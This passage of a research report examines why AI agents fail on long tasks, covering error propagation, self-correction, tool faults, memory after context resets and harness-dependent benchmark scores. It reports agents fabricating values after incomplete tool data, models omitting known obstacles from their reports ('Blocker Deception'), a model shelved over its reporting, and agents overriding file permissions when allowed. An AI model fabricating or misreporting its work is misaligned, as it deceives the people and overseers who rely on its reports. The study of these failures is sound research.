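If the error rate is constant, the last two figures correspond to about one mistake in 1,900 steps for Claude 4 Sonnet and one in 9,800 for GPT-5. A test of 1,000 separate steps would probably show no mistakes by either model, so it would not reveal that one could handle a task five times as long as the other. But these figures are limited evidence about handoffs between turns, because the model receives the whole list at once and never has to resume from an earlier answer. A model could also, in principle, learn to add a list in parallel. The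 researchers therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel, and again found that models needed written reasoning to get beyond the first steps.

### What later experiments found

Several studies from 2026 confirm that errors in the context harm performance, and they cast doubt on whether reasoning removes the problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%. The new errors resembled the old ones in structure, and neither outside feedback nor successful self-checking eliminated the effect.

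In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers as the model's own earlier replies to questions about geometric shapes. Accuracy fell for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 37% on average. Reasoning did not fully protect Gemini, which was allowed to reason up to a fixed limit before answering.

In this test, unlike the running sum, the user asks the same question again, so the model can copy the planted answer. Among seven smaller models that had seen ten planted errors on a set of science questions, at least three-quarters of the wrong answers were copies. In the running sum, each turn brings a new word, and an old total is rarely a plausible answer. Resistance therefore probably depends on the task as well as the model. An agent that retries a failed step is in the situation Nam and colleagues tested, so the Qwen3 result should not reassure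 anyone about that case.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, more directly separated keeping a running count from processing each record. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, processed 400 records one at a time while counting them, and made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, although the extra text added only about 800 tokens (word fragments) to a prompt of nearly 6,000. The model's accuracy in processing individual records did not clearly change, so grading only that work would not have revealed the counting failure.

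Serval also changed the count once, by adding ten. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. Under Sinha and colleagues' rule for turn accuracy, each later turn would count as correct, because the model adds one every time. So a model can fail at a long task without self-conditioning, by carrying a wrong value forward. The experiment covers one small model and very simple counting, so it does not show how often stronger models do the same.

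*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) instead attributes failures on long tasks to short-sighted early choices, from which agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered. Agents that looked ahead before choosing did much better. These findings are compatible with the running-sum result, which shows only that execution can fail when the plan is perfect, but they count against treating most failures on long tasks as failures of execution.

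*Debugging code world models* (2026) examined a model trained to trace what a computer program does. The model had to follow five objects as they changed places, and its accuracy collapsed after 64 steps. When the researchers supplied the correct operation at each step, it was still 90% accurate at 128 steps. It had usually failed by writing down the wrong operation, which made its record of the objects wrong from then on. A model whose training shows the full state at every step can therefore learn to carry state over long sequences, so the weakness in the running sum need not be permanent.

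### The calculator objection

One objection is that the experiment makes the task hard by ruling out the obvious solution, since a modern agent can write a few lines of code that keep the running total without error. Sinha and colleagues accept that tools can transfer execution from a model to a reliable program. But they reply that much reasoning is too vague to turn into a program, and that a model needs reliable execution even to call the right tools.

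A calculator alone would help less than it seems, because the models could already add two numbers almost perfectly. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) asked the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to compute an MD5 hash, a fixed-length code derived from a piece of text. The calculation takes 196 calls to software tools that do all the arithmetic. The tools always return correct results, but the model has to carry four large numbers from one call to the next and put them in the right places.

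With one provider, the model produced the correct code in 21 of the 34 runs that reached an answer. Another 71 runs never reached an answer, though some were development runs that the researchers stopped. In the completed runs that failed, the tools made no errors, but the model passed them a wrong number, most often while moving the four numbers to their new positions between rounds. This is a preliminary study from a small company with an uneven set of runs, so the success rate is uncertain, but it shows that exact arithmetic does not guarantee a correct result.

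Pai and Xian also found that success collapsed when they removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context. Sinha and colleagues had suggested that removing such reasoning might protect a model from its past mistakes, but evidently it can also remove something the model needs.

A notepad is a more promising remedy than a calculator, but the running-sum task already provides a simple notepad, because the model's last answer contains the previous total. Serval tested a better one, a reminder of the true count before each message. With it, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs with the planted error. When irrelevant text was also added, none of a separate set of 20 runs with a reminder had a counting error, compared with 15 of 20 runs without one. But the reminder came from outside the model and was always right. If the model had kept its own notes after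 the planted error, it would probably have written down the wrong count.

The objection is therefore right when a program can store and update the state. Sinha and colleagues call progress on their task necessary for long real-world work, which is too strong for an agent that can keep its totals in a spreadsheet. The experiment still shows that near-perfect scores on lookup and addition don't predict success when a model has to combine the two skills and keep a running total.

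In many projects, a program can store the state but can't determine what belongs in it. Code in the records project could keep the list of merged customers and apply it correctly to every invoice, but it would store the wrong meaning of status code H just as reliably.

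## Noticing that an earlier step went wrong

Correcting an error such as the misread status code H takes four abilities, and noticing the error is only the first. With the date fault in the records project, the agent has to detect that an invoice date is wrong, find the cause in the export, repair the export, and redo whatever depended on the old file, such as the late fee calculation.

The six-stage model gave detection its own probability, *d*, and combined everything after detection into *r*. An agent that managed each of the four abilities 90% of the time would complete the correction only 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), and a single recovery rate would not show which ability had failed. Researchers use fault injection to separate the abilities. They plant a fault, so that they know where it is and what the correct result would have been, and record what the model does.

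### Reviewing an answer without new evidence

Language models can become less accurate when they review their own answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again, without telling them whether the first answer was right. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

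Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but the researchers had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so the model didn't have to detect its own errors. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Accuracy can't fall under this rule, because the model never gets the chance to change a right answer into a wrong one.

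Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes separately from correcting them. Models were poor at finding the mistake in step-by-step reasoning, but when the researchers told a model where it was and let the model continue from there, results improved on all five kinds of task. A small classifier trained on other kinds of task found mistakes better than a large model asked to find them, so the system that finds an error need not be the one that corrects it.

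These results are for models from 2023. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) repeated the location test with reasoning models and reports that they have begun to identify their own errors, which ordinary models do poorly. But this test puts everything the model needs in one short text, while in the records project the evidence may be in a file the agent last opened three steps ago.

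### The same error in two places

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may not know any better, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing the same error in two positions. In the simplest example, someone asks for 1 + 1 and the text gives the answer as 3. In one version, the wrong answer is part of the user's message. In the other, Tsui put it at the start of the model's own reply and let the model continue. The measure compares how often the model still reached the right final answer:

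blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text)

For example, a model that recovers from the user's errors 80% of the time and from its own 20% of the time has a blind spot of 75%. Tsui tested models with 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics solutions with planted errors and 448 solutions in which language models had made real errors. Across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model of the time, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

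Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could often repair the error once prompted to look again. Tsui attributes the problem to training data. Ordinary training conversations rarely contain words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while many examples written by reasoning models contain dozens. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 of these reasoning-model examples reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and some were slightly better at correcting their own errors than the user's.

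The 64.5% doesn't estimate how often models overlook their mistakes in normal use. When Tsui showed models errors that models had made and left uncorrected, presented as the user's text, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have known how to correct the rest. The two versions also differ in the error's position as well as its author, since an error in the user's message comes before a new reply, while an error in the model's text comes in the middle of one. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate these influences.

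Even so, the result is a reason to be careful with troubleshooting tests. They usually ask a model to find the fault in someone else's work, so a good score may overstate how well the model finds faults in its own. This blind spot differs from self-conditioning, in which old mistakes lead to new ones, but an agent could have both problems. As a possible remedy, Tsui suggests passing an agent's output to another agent, which would receive it as outside input.

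### Faults planted in an agent's tools

Agents also receive errors from the tools they use. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted such errors in 24 tasks, each with several user requests, in simulated systems for work such as managing files, trading shares and booking travel. Kraishan tested six models: a reasoning model and an ordinary one from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each faulted run contained one of four kinds of fault. Three kinds produced an error message, because the call timed out, the tool had disappeared or a parameter had a new name. The fourth was silent because the tool returned a wrong value in the correct format, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item.

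The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a silent fault. They also raised false alarms in 26.8% of runs with no fault. If false alarms are equally common in runs with faults, the agents actually detected about 44% of the silent faults, since (0.588 − 0.268)/(1 − 0.268) ≈ 0.44, and about 88% of the faults that produced an error message.

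An error message makes detection easy because it arrives when the failure happens, identifies the call that failed and requires no knowledge of the subject. To notice a silent fault, the agent has to compare the result with what it expected. It can reject a fuel level higher than the tank can hold, but many wrong values look plausible. The detection rates for the three faults with error messages were within a point of one another, although each fault required a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error signal and pay less attention to the content.

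False alarms make silent faults even harder to deal with. If one tool result in 20 were silently wrong, about nine in ten alarms from an agent with the detection and false-alarm rates above would concern correct results. Investigating every alarm would take a lot of time, and the work of Huang and colleagues suggests that the agent might replace some correct results with wrong ones. Kraishan instructed one pair of Claude models to check every result, but this had no clear effect on their detection of silent faults, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

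The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary models from the same families. The tasks differ from Tsui's, which may explain why the two findings seem to conflict. A model can recompute a sum from the numbers in front of it, but it can't recompute an account balance stored only in the trading system. Kraishan also judged detection from what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as missing it. The comparison covered only three pairs of models, so it can't establish much about reasoning models in general.

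### Incomplete data and confident answers

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, examined the answers agents give after a fault. They ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases, using nine kinds of fault, for 2,100 runs in total. A language model classified each final answer by comparing it with the correct one. An answer counted as a fabrication if it stated wrong or unsupported values, and as an honest failure if it reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result. Overall, 45.6% of runs ended correctly, 17.3% in fabrication and 37.1% in honest failure. The table shows how much these outcomes varied by fault.

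| Fault | Can a retry succeed? | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | No | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | No | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | No | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Database locked | Half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

"Fabrication" is a strong word for some of these answers. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up correctly and reported $32,000 as the revenue from all rows, when the true figure was $48,750. It may simply have failed to notice that rows were missing. Either way, whoever received the figure would have had no reason to doubt it.

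To check that the content of the fault was responsible, Kaynar and colleagues kept the tool and the moment of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned incomplete data, and in 16.0% when it returned a clear refusal. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated least often of the four agents, in 5.5% of its runs overall, but did so in 27.2% of its runs with incomplete data. None of the four was among the strongest models of late 2026, so these rates may be too high for newer agents. The pattern across faults is more likely to hold, because it appeared in agents of very different strength.

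Written reasoning helped somewhat. When the researchers removed it, fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. A second, stronger model that monitored the agent helped more, raising correct answers to 56.3% and lowering fabrications to 10.8%. Part of this monitor was ordinary code that checked whether the figures in the answer matched the tools' output.

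The monitor helped much less with incomplete data, where fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It began supervising an agent's steps only after an error had appeared, and in 224 of 324 such runs it never acted. The check on the final answer was also little use, because an agent that receives only half the rows can still add them correctly. To catch the fault, a checker needs independent information, such as the number of rows the table should contain.

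### Retrying and replanning

After noticing a fault, an agent can retry the same action in case conditions have changed, or it can replan. The right choice depends on whether the fault is temporary. Kaynar and colleagues made timeouts, network errors and locked databases temporary, giving each retry a 50% chance of success. The other six faults never cleared, so the agent had to find another route to the data or report that it couldn't get them.

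Suppose an agent can't tell which kind of fault it faces and considers both equally likely. The first retry has a 25% chance of success. After *n* failed retries, the probability that the fault is temporary falls to 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), and the chance that the next retry succeeds is half of that: 17% after one failed retry, 10% after two and 6% after three. A good agent therefore stops retrying quite soon, and even sooner if the error message is "permission denied".

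When a fault was permanent, agents reached the right answer in 10.9% of runs where they retried the same failing call three or more times, compared with 45.1% of runs where they retried once or not at all. The retries may not have caused the difference, since agents probably retried most when they had few alternatives. In most of the runs with three or more retries, the agent did at least admit that it had failed.

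When a fault is silent, retrying can mislead the agent. The faults that returned incomplete or malformed data also affected repeated calls, so a second result could seem to confirm the first. In the records project, a second export with the same settings would contain the same wrong dates. The agent needs a different kind of check, such as comparing a few invoices with the paper originals.

Kraishan measured recovery by checking whether a run left the simulated system in the same final state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs of the same task agreed only 63.3% of the time, so the baseline is 63.3% rather than 100%. Recovery rates after timeouts, renamed parameters and silent faults were between 59% and 61%, within normal variation. Only the loss of a tool, which no retry could undo, clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%.

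The recovery rate for silent faults is less reassuring than it looks, because it measures only the state of the system. An agent that reads a wrong balance and passes it on to the user leaves the account unchanged, so the measure misses the error. The measure of replanning is also generous, since it counts any next action that differs from the failed one. Correcting a parameter name counts, though that is a much smaller change than revising the rest of a project. By that measure, the reasoning models replanned 10.4 points more often than their ordinary counterparts, but they recovered no more often.

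Agents also recovered about equally often whether or not they noticed the fault, in 55.6% of the runs in which they did and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. Silent faults, which agents often missed, were among the easier ones to recover from, and this hid part of any benefit from noticing. After Kraishan controlled for fault type and model, noticing was associated with somewhat better recovery, but the association was too uncertain to rule out chance.

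The tester also decides which repairs an agent may make. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing the permissions on a locked file. When they lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success on the affected tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the smallest Llama model's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. A tester who decides in advance which repairs to permit could miss this difference. Outside a test, someone may have locked the file on purpose, in which case changing its permissions would breach security.

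### Locating the step and redoing what depended on it

In both tool experiments, the agent sees the faulty result as soon as the call returns. If the agent notices the problem at once, it also knows where the problem occurred. The misread status code H is a harder case, because the first error messages appear three steps after the error.

The experiments also provide little evidence about redoing the affected work. Kraishan's silent fault changed only the value that the tool returned and left the underlying data intact, so agents had no damaged system to restore. Neither study separately scored whether an agent found every later result that depended on the fault.

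A test of all four abilities could use the records project. The tester would plant the wrong meaning of H at step two, let the agent continue from its own work and ask four questions afterwards:

- Did the agent treat the rejected invoices as a sign of an earlier error?
- Did it trace the error to the field decision at step two?
- Did it correct the meaning of the code?
- Did it recover the deleted head offices and repeat the later steps that the error had affected?

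In some runs, the tester would reveal the location of the fault, as Tyen and colleagues did, to find out how much of the loss comes from failing to locate it. Runs without a fault would provide the false-alarm rate and show how much the results vary by chance. The budget should be too tight for the agent to start the whole project again. Restarting would repair the damage without the agent having to know which results depended on H, and it might be infeasible in a project lasting weeks.

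### Leaving known obstacles out of a report

An agent may detect a fault and not report it. Suppose the new system rejects 300 of the 50,000 records with a clear error message. The agent loads the rest and reports that loading is complete. This becomes a silent failure for the person who relies on the report and shuts down the old system, even though the agent received the error.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers this problem in a section titled "Blocker Deception". According to OpenAI's summary, reproduced in the newsletter thezvi, the new models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed similarly to the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

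That sentence gives the direction of the change but not its size, so it can't be used to estimate how often these models leave something out. It does describe the obstacles as known, so better detection alone would not solve the problem. It also shows that a newer model can report less reliably than its predecessor.

OpenAI had already met a similar problem in September, when it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short partly in how it reported its work to users. OpenAI treats such reporting at least partly as a matter of honesty, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a "Broken Search Tool" test among its tests for deceptive interactions with users.

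An experiment by Kaynar and colleagues suggests that failures to report and failures to notice need different remedies. They told their agents to report unavailable data and never to state a value that no tool had returned. With these instructions, fabrications fell from 15% of runs to 6% when a tool had denied permission. When the data were incomplete, the rate went from 38% to 40%, because the agents couldn't report gaps they hadn't noticed.

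A pass-or-fail grade treats an honest failure and a fabrication alike, although they affect the next step very differently. Someone who knows that the data are missing can look for another source, but someone who receives a confident wrong answer will build on it. Fabricated findings caused the same problem in a real espionage campaign. A tester can measure omissions by counting the unresolved errors that appear in the log of the agent's tool calls but not in its report.

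## Resuming a project after the working memory is cleared

An agent that resumes work after a context reset depends on its own earlier report in the same way. If the saved notes omit a rejected batch of records or present a guess as a fact, the agent will build on those notes with no memory of what actually happened.

### From a full context window to a new session

Suppose the agent in the records project has finished steps one to three, and its commands and their results have nearly filled the context window. Carrying the project past that point takes five operations:

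1. The agent saves some of its work outside the window while it still can. It might write the list of merged customers to a file and the field decisions to a page of notes.
2. The scaffold makes room, either by truncation, which drops the oldest messages, or by compaction, which replaces the conversation with a summary.
3. Work resumes with the original instructions, whatever text is left, and perhaps a file of notes that the scaffold always loads.
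4. The agent looks up anything else it needs, by opening a file it knows about or by searching the stored text.
5. It compares what it finds with the current state of the work, for example by counting the records in the new database.

Truncation discards old decisions that later steps need. It also keeps the context window nearly full for much of a long task, which can slightly impair a model's performance, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

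Compaction frees more space, but it requires judging what to keep, and each new summary is based on the previous one. If a detail has a 95% chance of being kept each time the summary is rewritten, it has only about a 60% chance of remaining after ten resets.

A file avoids this repeated rewriting, but the agent has to know that it exists and when to open it. Many memory systems therefore search on the agent's behalf. A common method, embedding retrieval, converts the query and every stored passage into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar, then returns the closest matches. Similarity in meaning doesn't show which of two passages is newer.

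### What has to survive

At least five kinds of information have to survive a reset, and each can get lost in its own way:

- The goal can lose its conditions. A summary might keep "move the customer records" and drop the Friday on which the licence for the old system ends.
- Decisions can lose their reasons. The note "H means on hold" may survive without the remark that this was a guess until the accounts department replied, and then the agent has no reason to reopen the decision.
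- Failed attempts can disappear because a summary of progress naturally describes what worked. The agent then tries again to load 50,000 records at once, and the system times out again.
- Pending results are easy to lose because they don't exist yet. An agent that forgets it has started a long reload may start a second one or never check how the first one ended.
- The locations of files can get lost while the files themselves are safe. If the agent doesn't know about the list of merges, it may repeat step three to recreate it.

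Outdated information can also remain in the agent's notes. When the accounts department explains that H means "head office", the agent may add a new note without deleting the old one, so that a later search returns either or both. Forgetting a dead end mostly wastes time, but using an outdated value can lead to a wrong action with no error message.

### Projects spread over many conversations

*RealMem* (Bian, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on simulated users who each pursue several projects at once, in eleven fields such as travel, fitness and code architecture. One language model played the user and another played the assistant. Other models extracted facts from each conversation and updated a schedule for later ones. The average user had 205 conversations totaling about 269,000 tokens.

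The 1,415 test questions arise from the projects. For example, a user with a 12-day travel plan asks to add the West Coast without making the trip longer. The memory system has to find the existing plan and its constraints, because the user doesn't repeat them.

Four memory systems each supplied GPT-4o with either 20 stored notes or five of the original conversations. GPT-4o wrote the answers and also graded whether they fitted the project's current state. The comparison was an ideal memory that supplied the information each answer required.

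| Memory system | Score from notes | Score from conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A-mem | 0.492 | 0.606 |
| Graph Memory | 0.497 | 0.567 |
| Mem0 | 0.514 | 0.609 |
| MemoryOS | 0.567 | not possible |
| Ideal memory | 0.804 | 0.696 |

The ideal memory did better with notes than with whole conversations, presumably because the notes contained less irrelevant text. The three real systems that could supply both did better with conversations. Their notes were shorter, but the systems left out or failed to find too much of the information needed for the answer. An agent that can't be sure of its notes should therefore keep the original records as well.

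MemoryOS scored below 0.4 on code architecture, its weakest field, which Bian and colleagues attribute to the strict dependencies in such work. A database move has the same kind of dependencies, so the results for travel or fitness may overstate performance on it. But GPT-4o is an old model, and a stronger one might make better use of imperfect notes. The benchmark's tasks also end with an answer in a conversation and involve no tools.

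### Finding a lesson in thousands of past actions

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used much longer histories, taken from agents carrying out tasks on customised websites. The sites included a shop, a forum and ServiceNow, a platform for companies' internal services. Annotators read the records of these runs and wrote 451 questions about what an experienced colleague would know, such as where to find a setting, what changes after a click, how to do a common job and which problems keep recurring. Some questions contain a false assumption that the answer has to point out.

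In the larger version of the test, a memory system processes about 500 past runs, or 115 million tokens. It then receives a question and returns at most 200,000 tokens of evidence, less than 0.2% of the history. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answers from that evidence. The test uses the same small model throughout so that the scores depend on the memory system.

Without any evidence, the model answered 1.3% of the questions correctly. The best ordinary retrieval system raised this to 48.5%, averaged over the larger version and a smaller version with 100 runs. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which searched the runs as ordinary files, reached 69.3%. When Wu and colleagues gave Codex a work procedure, an index of the runs and a search script, it reached 72.5%.

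These results also favour keeping the original records and searching them when a question comes up, rather than deciding in advance what will matter. But this approach is slower. The improved Codex system took about two minutes per question, while ordinary retrieval took less than a second. For an agent that consults its memory hundreds of times in a project, the delays would add up to hours.

About half the runs in each history failed, and many questions could be answered only from those runs, so a memory that stored only successful procedures would have lost the answers. Questions about recurring problems were still among the hardest for the best system, which answered 48% of them correctly when the history held 100 runs and 45% when it held 500.

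Finding the right record was only part of the difficulty. When the researchers gave Codex only the runs that contained the answers, it correctly answered 90% of questions overall, excluding those with false assumptions, but only 52% of questions about recurring problems. Judging by the gaps between the reported scores, there were only about 30 questions about recurring problems, so the 52% figure is rough. Still, the result suggests that an agent can have a complete record of a dead end and fail to learn from it.

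Wu and colleagues measured the quality of memory separately from the success of the work, so their scores don't show what an agent would do with the evidence. The histories also came from earlier runs by other agents. An agent relying on its own memory would produce a different history, because each mistaken recollection would affect what it did next.

### Recalling a fact and acting on it

The wording of a test question shows that a fact matters and often which fact it is. In the middle of a project, the agent has to recognise without a prompt that something in its notes bears on the next command. It then has to choose the latest version of the fact, put it in the right place and combine it with any other facts required for the command. The agent in the records project could correctly answer "What does H mean?" and still export the customers with the old conversion table.

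Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, built the MERIT benchmark to measure whether agents act on what they remember. Its tasks run over four to six sessions and are set in customer support, computer operations and personal assistance. In one session, a customer might agree to a partial refund but tell the agent not to pay it yet. In the hardest version, a later session changes the amount, and another then requires the payment without stating the amount. A program checks the resulting database, so an agent that pays the old amount gets no credit even if its reply mentions the right one.

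The researchers had to close two loopholes. They checked that the agent couldn't find the amount in the final session's instructions or in the database. They also required the database to become correct during that session, because some agents had paid refunds early, which made the final session look successful.

The main comparison covered GPT-4.1, a smaller version of it and Claude Haiku 4.5. Without memory, they almost always failed tasks that needed an updated fact. The table gives their success rates with different memories, as ranges across the three models and three kinds of work.

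| Memory | What the agent receives | Success with updated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Full replay | Transcripts of all earlier sessions | 100% |
| Summary | A summary rewritten after every session | 80–100% |
| Fact store | A list in which new values replace old ones | 70–100% |
| Embedding retrieval | Stored passages that resemble the task | 30–95% |

Embedding retrieval often returned the old and new values together, with no dates to tell them apart. The other methods either showed the order of events or removed the old value. In a pilot study, adding retrieval to the fact store made it worse, because the search returned values the store had already replaced.

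In the same pilot, retrieval supplied the latest value in 55 of the sessions that needed an updated fact, but the agent acted on it in only 30. A test of retrieval alone would have counted all 55 as successes. The true count may be somewhat above 30, because a comparison with human judgement found that the automatic check sometimes missed values the agent had reformatted. Even agents with full transcripts ignored up to half of the facts they held when a task required several at once.

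Methods with the same name can perform very differently. In an early version of MERIT, the "summary" only cut off text, and agents succeeded with updated facts in 0% to 15% of cases, depending on the kind of work. With summaries written by a language model, they succeeded in 70% to 100%. When a language model replaced the fact store's hand-written rules for extracting facts, success on computer operations tasks that needed several facts fell from 100% to 40%, because the model missed facts that the rules had caught.

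These series are short, which favours both full replay and summaries. A project that has outgrown its context window can't be replayed in full, and a summary rewritten fifty times has many more chances to lose a detail than one rewritten five times. The users and data are artificial, and most of the models were far from the strongest of 2026. But the weakness of retrieval is not confined to the older models. When Mishra and Mishra repeated the updated refund tasks with the newer Claude Sonnet 5, it succeeded 75% of the time with retrieval and every time with summaries or the fact store.

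Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of these tasks even with full transcripts, but it failed for a different reason. It quoted the updated amount correctly and then declined to pay, because the only record of the change was its own messages repeating the customer's claim. A careful employee might do the same, but MERIT counts it as a failure. An evaluator who reads only the final score could mistake this caution for poor memory and so underestimate what the model could do for someone who gave it better proof or removed its reluctance.

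### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The software around a model, called a harness, sometimes discards information the model has already worked out. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must discover. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on these games with one harness and 99.9% with another.

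ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two harnesses differed. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It gives the model the information needed to solve each game and lets it carry notes forward, but the model has to decide what to put in them. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations.

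The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results separate that setting from the harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so the small differences within the adapter column mean little. The differences between the columns are much too large to dismiss as noise. With the adapter and no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

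An earlier experiment by OpenAI suggests how this can happen. With ARC Prize's usual harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move. It could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and compacted older messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

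If a model has to reconstruct its understanding at every move, more reasoning per move should help, and it mostly did for Astra in the Standard harness. The exception was the low reasoning setting, which scored below no reasoning at all, possibly because a model with no private reasoning writes more of its thinking in the visible text, which is kept between moves. ARC Prize's results can't confirm this explanation.

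They also can't show how much each feature of the adapter contributed. Astra gained 61 points even with reasoning set to none, when there should be little private reasoning to preserve. Much of that gain probably came from compaction or some other difference in how the two harnesses handle the conversation.

Poor note-taking does not obviously explain the lower scores, since ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. The notes recorded objects, rules and unfinished plans in an invented shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". But even good notes contain only what seemed worth writing down at the time. When Astra solved the same game at the same reasoning effort in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished 3.66 times faster, so the extra memory saved work even when the notes had been enough to solve the game.

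### How much of the carried state belongs to the model

According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory its developer built for it. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings its own products use. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but it is right that few customers would choose to discard a model's reasoning after every action.

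The adapter's features contain no knowledge of any particular game. They preserve what Astra produced, so the understanding of the rules came from the model, and the developer's software kept it available. Other harnesses contribute much more. The Decoder reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game, so the result depended heavily on what people had built into the software.

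Notes from another model can have a similar effect. Agno, which makes software for agents, claims that a smaller Gemini model scored 37.33 by itself and 96.42 with notes from GPT-5.6. If the notes came from the same games, they may have contained much of the solution, and the second score would partly measure what GPT-5.6 had learned.

Researchers can measure the effects of the model and the memory separately by changing one and holding the other fixed. Under the Standard harness, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the most widely shared comparison, Sol's 7.8% against Astra's 99.9%, uses a different harness for each model. TNW had earlier published that comparison itself. With Astra at maximum effort, changing only the harness added 36 points. Assigning fixed shares of the 99.9%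 to the model and the memory would be a mistake, because better memory helps most when the model has learned something worth keeping.

A dangerous-capability evaluation should test the system that the actor could use. OpenAI offers retained reasoning and compaction to ordinary customers through its API, so a test without them could greatly underestimate what those customers can do. The probability of a sound handoff, *h* in the six-stage model, therefore applies only to a particular combination of AI model and memory. An evaluator who changes either has to measure *h* again.

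The adapter can conceal whether a model can write down what someone else would need to continue, but the Standard harness still measures it. This skill matters when a project passes to a different model or a person, because neither can use private reasoning stored in one developer's format. Visible notes also let a tester trace when a wrong value entered the project.

ARC Prize describes the games as tightly bounded, with fixed mechanics and goals, and doesn't claim that Astra's score makes it a general intelligence. Nothing in a game changes while the agent is away. But in the records project, the accounts department may explain the status code overnight, and the sales staff may add customers to the old system. Even perfectly preserved reasoning would then be out of date, and the agent would have to check it against the current database before taking the next step.

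## Running a business or a software project for weeks

The longer a project runs, the more it depends on events outside the agent's control, so its notes fall out of date more often. In the records project, the agent may wait four days for the accounts department to explain status code H. It may promise the sales staff a working system on Monday, and must then remember to deliver it. It can also drift from its goal, for example by perfecting postal addresses while the licence for the old system runs out. Some mistakes do no harm for days. For example, if the agent switches off the nightly backup to save disk space, this causes no problems until someone needs a backup.

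Researchers and companies have met all of these difficulties in harmless projects, mainly small shops and large pieces of software.

### A simulated vending machine

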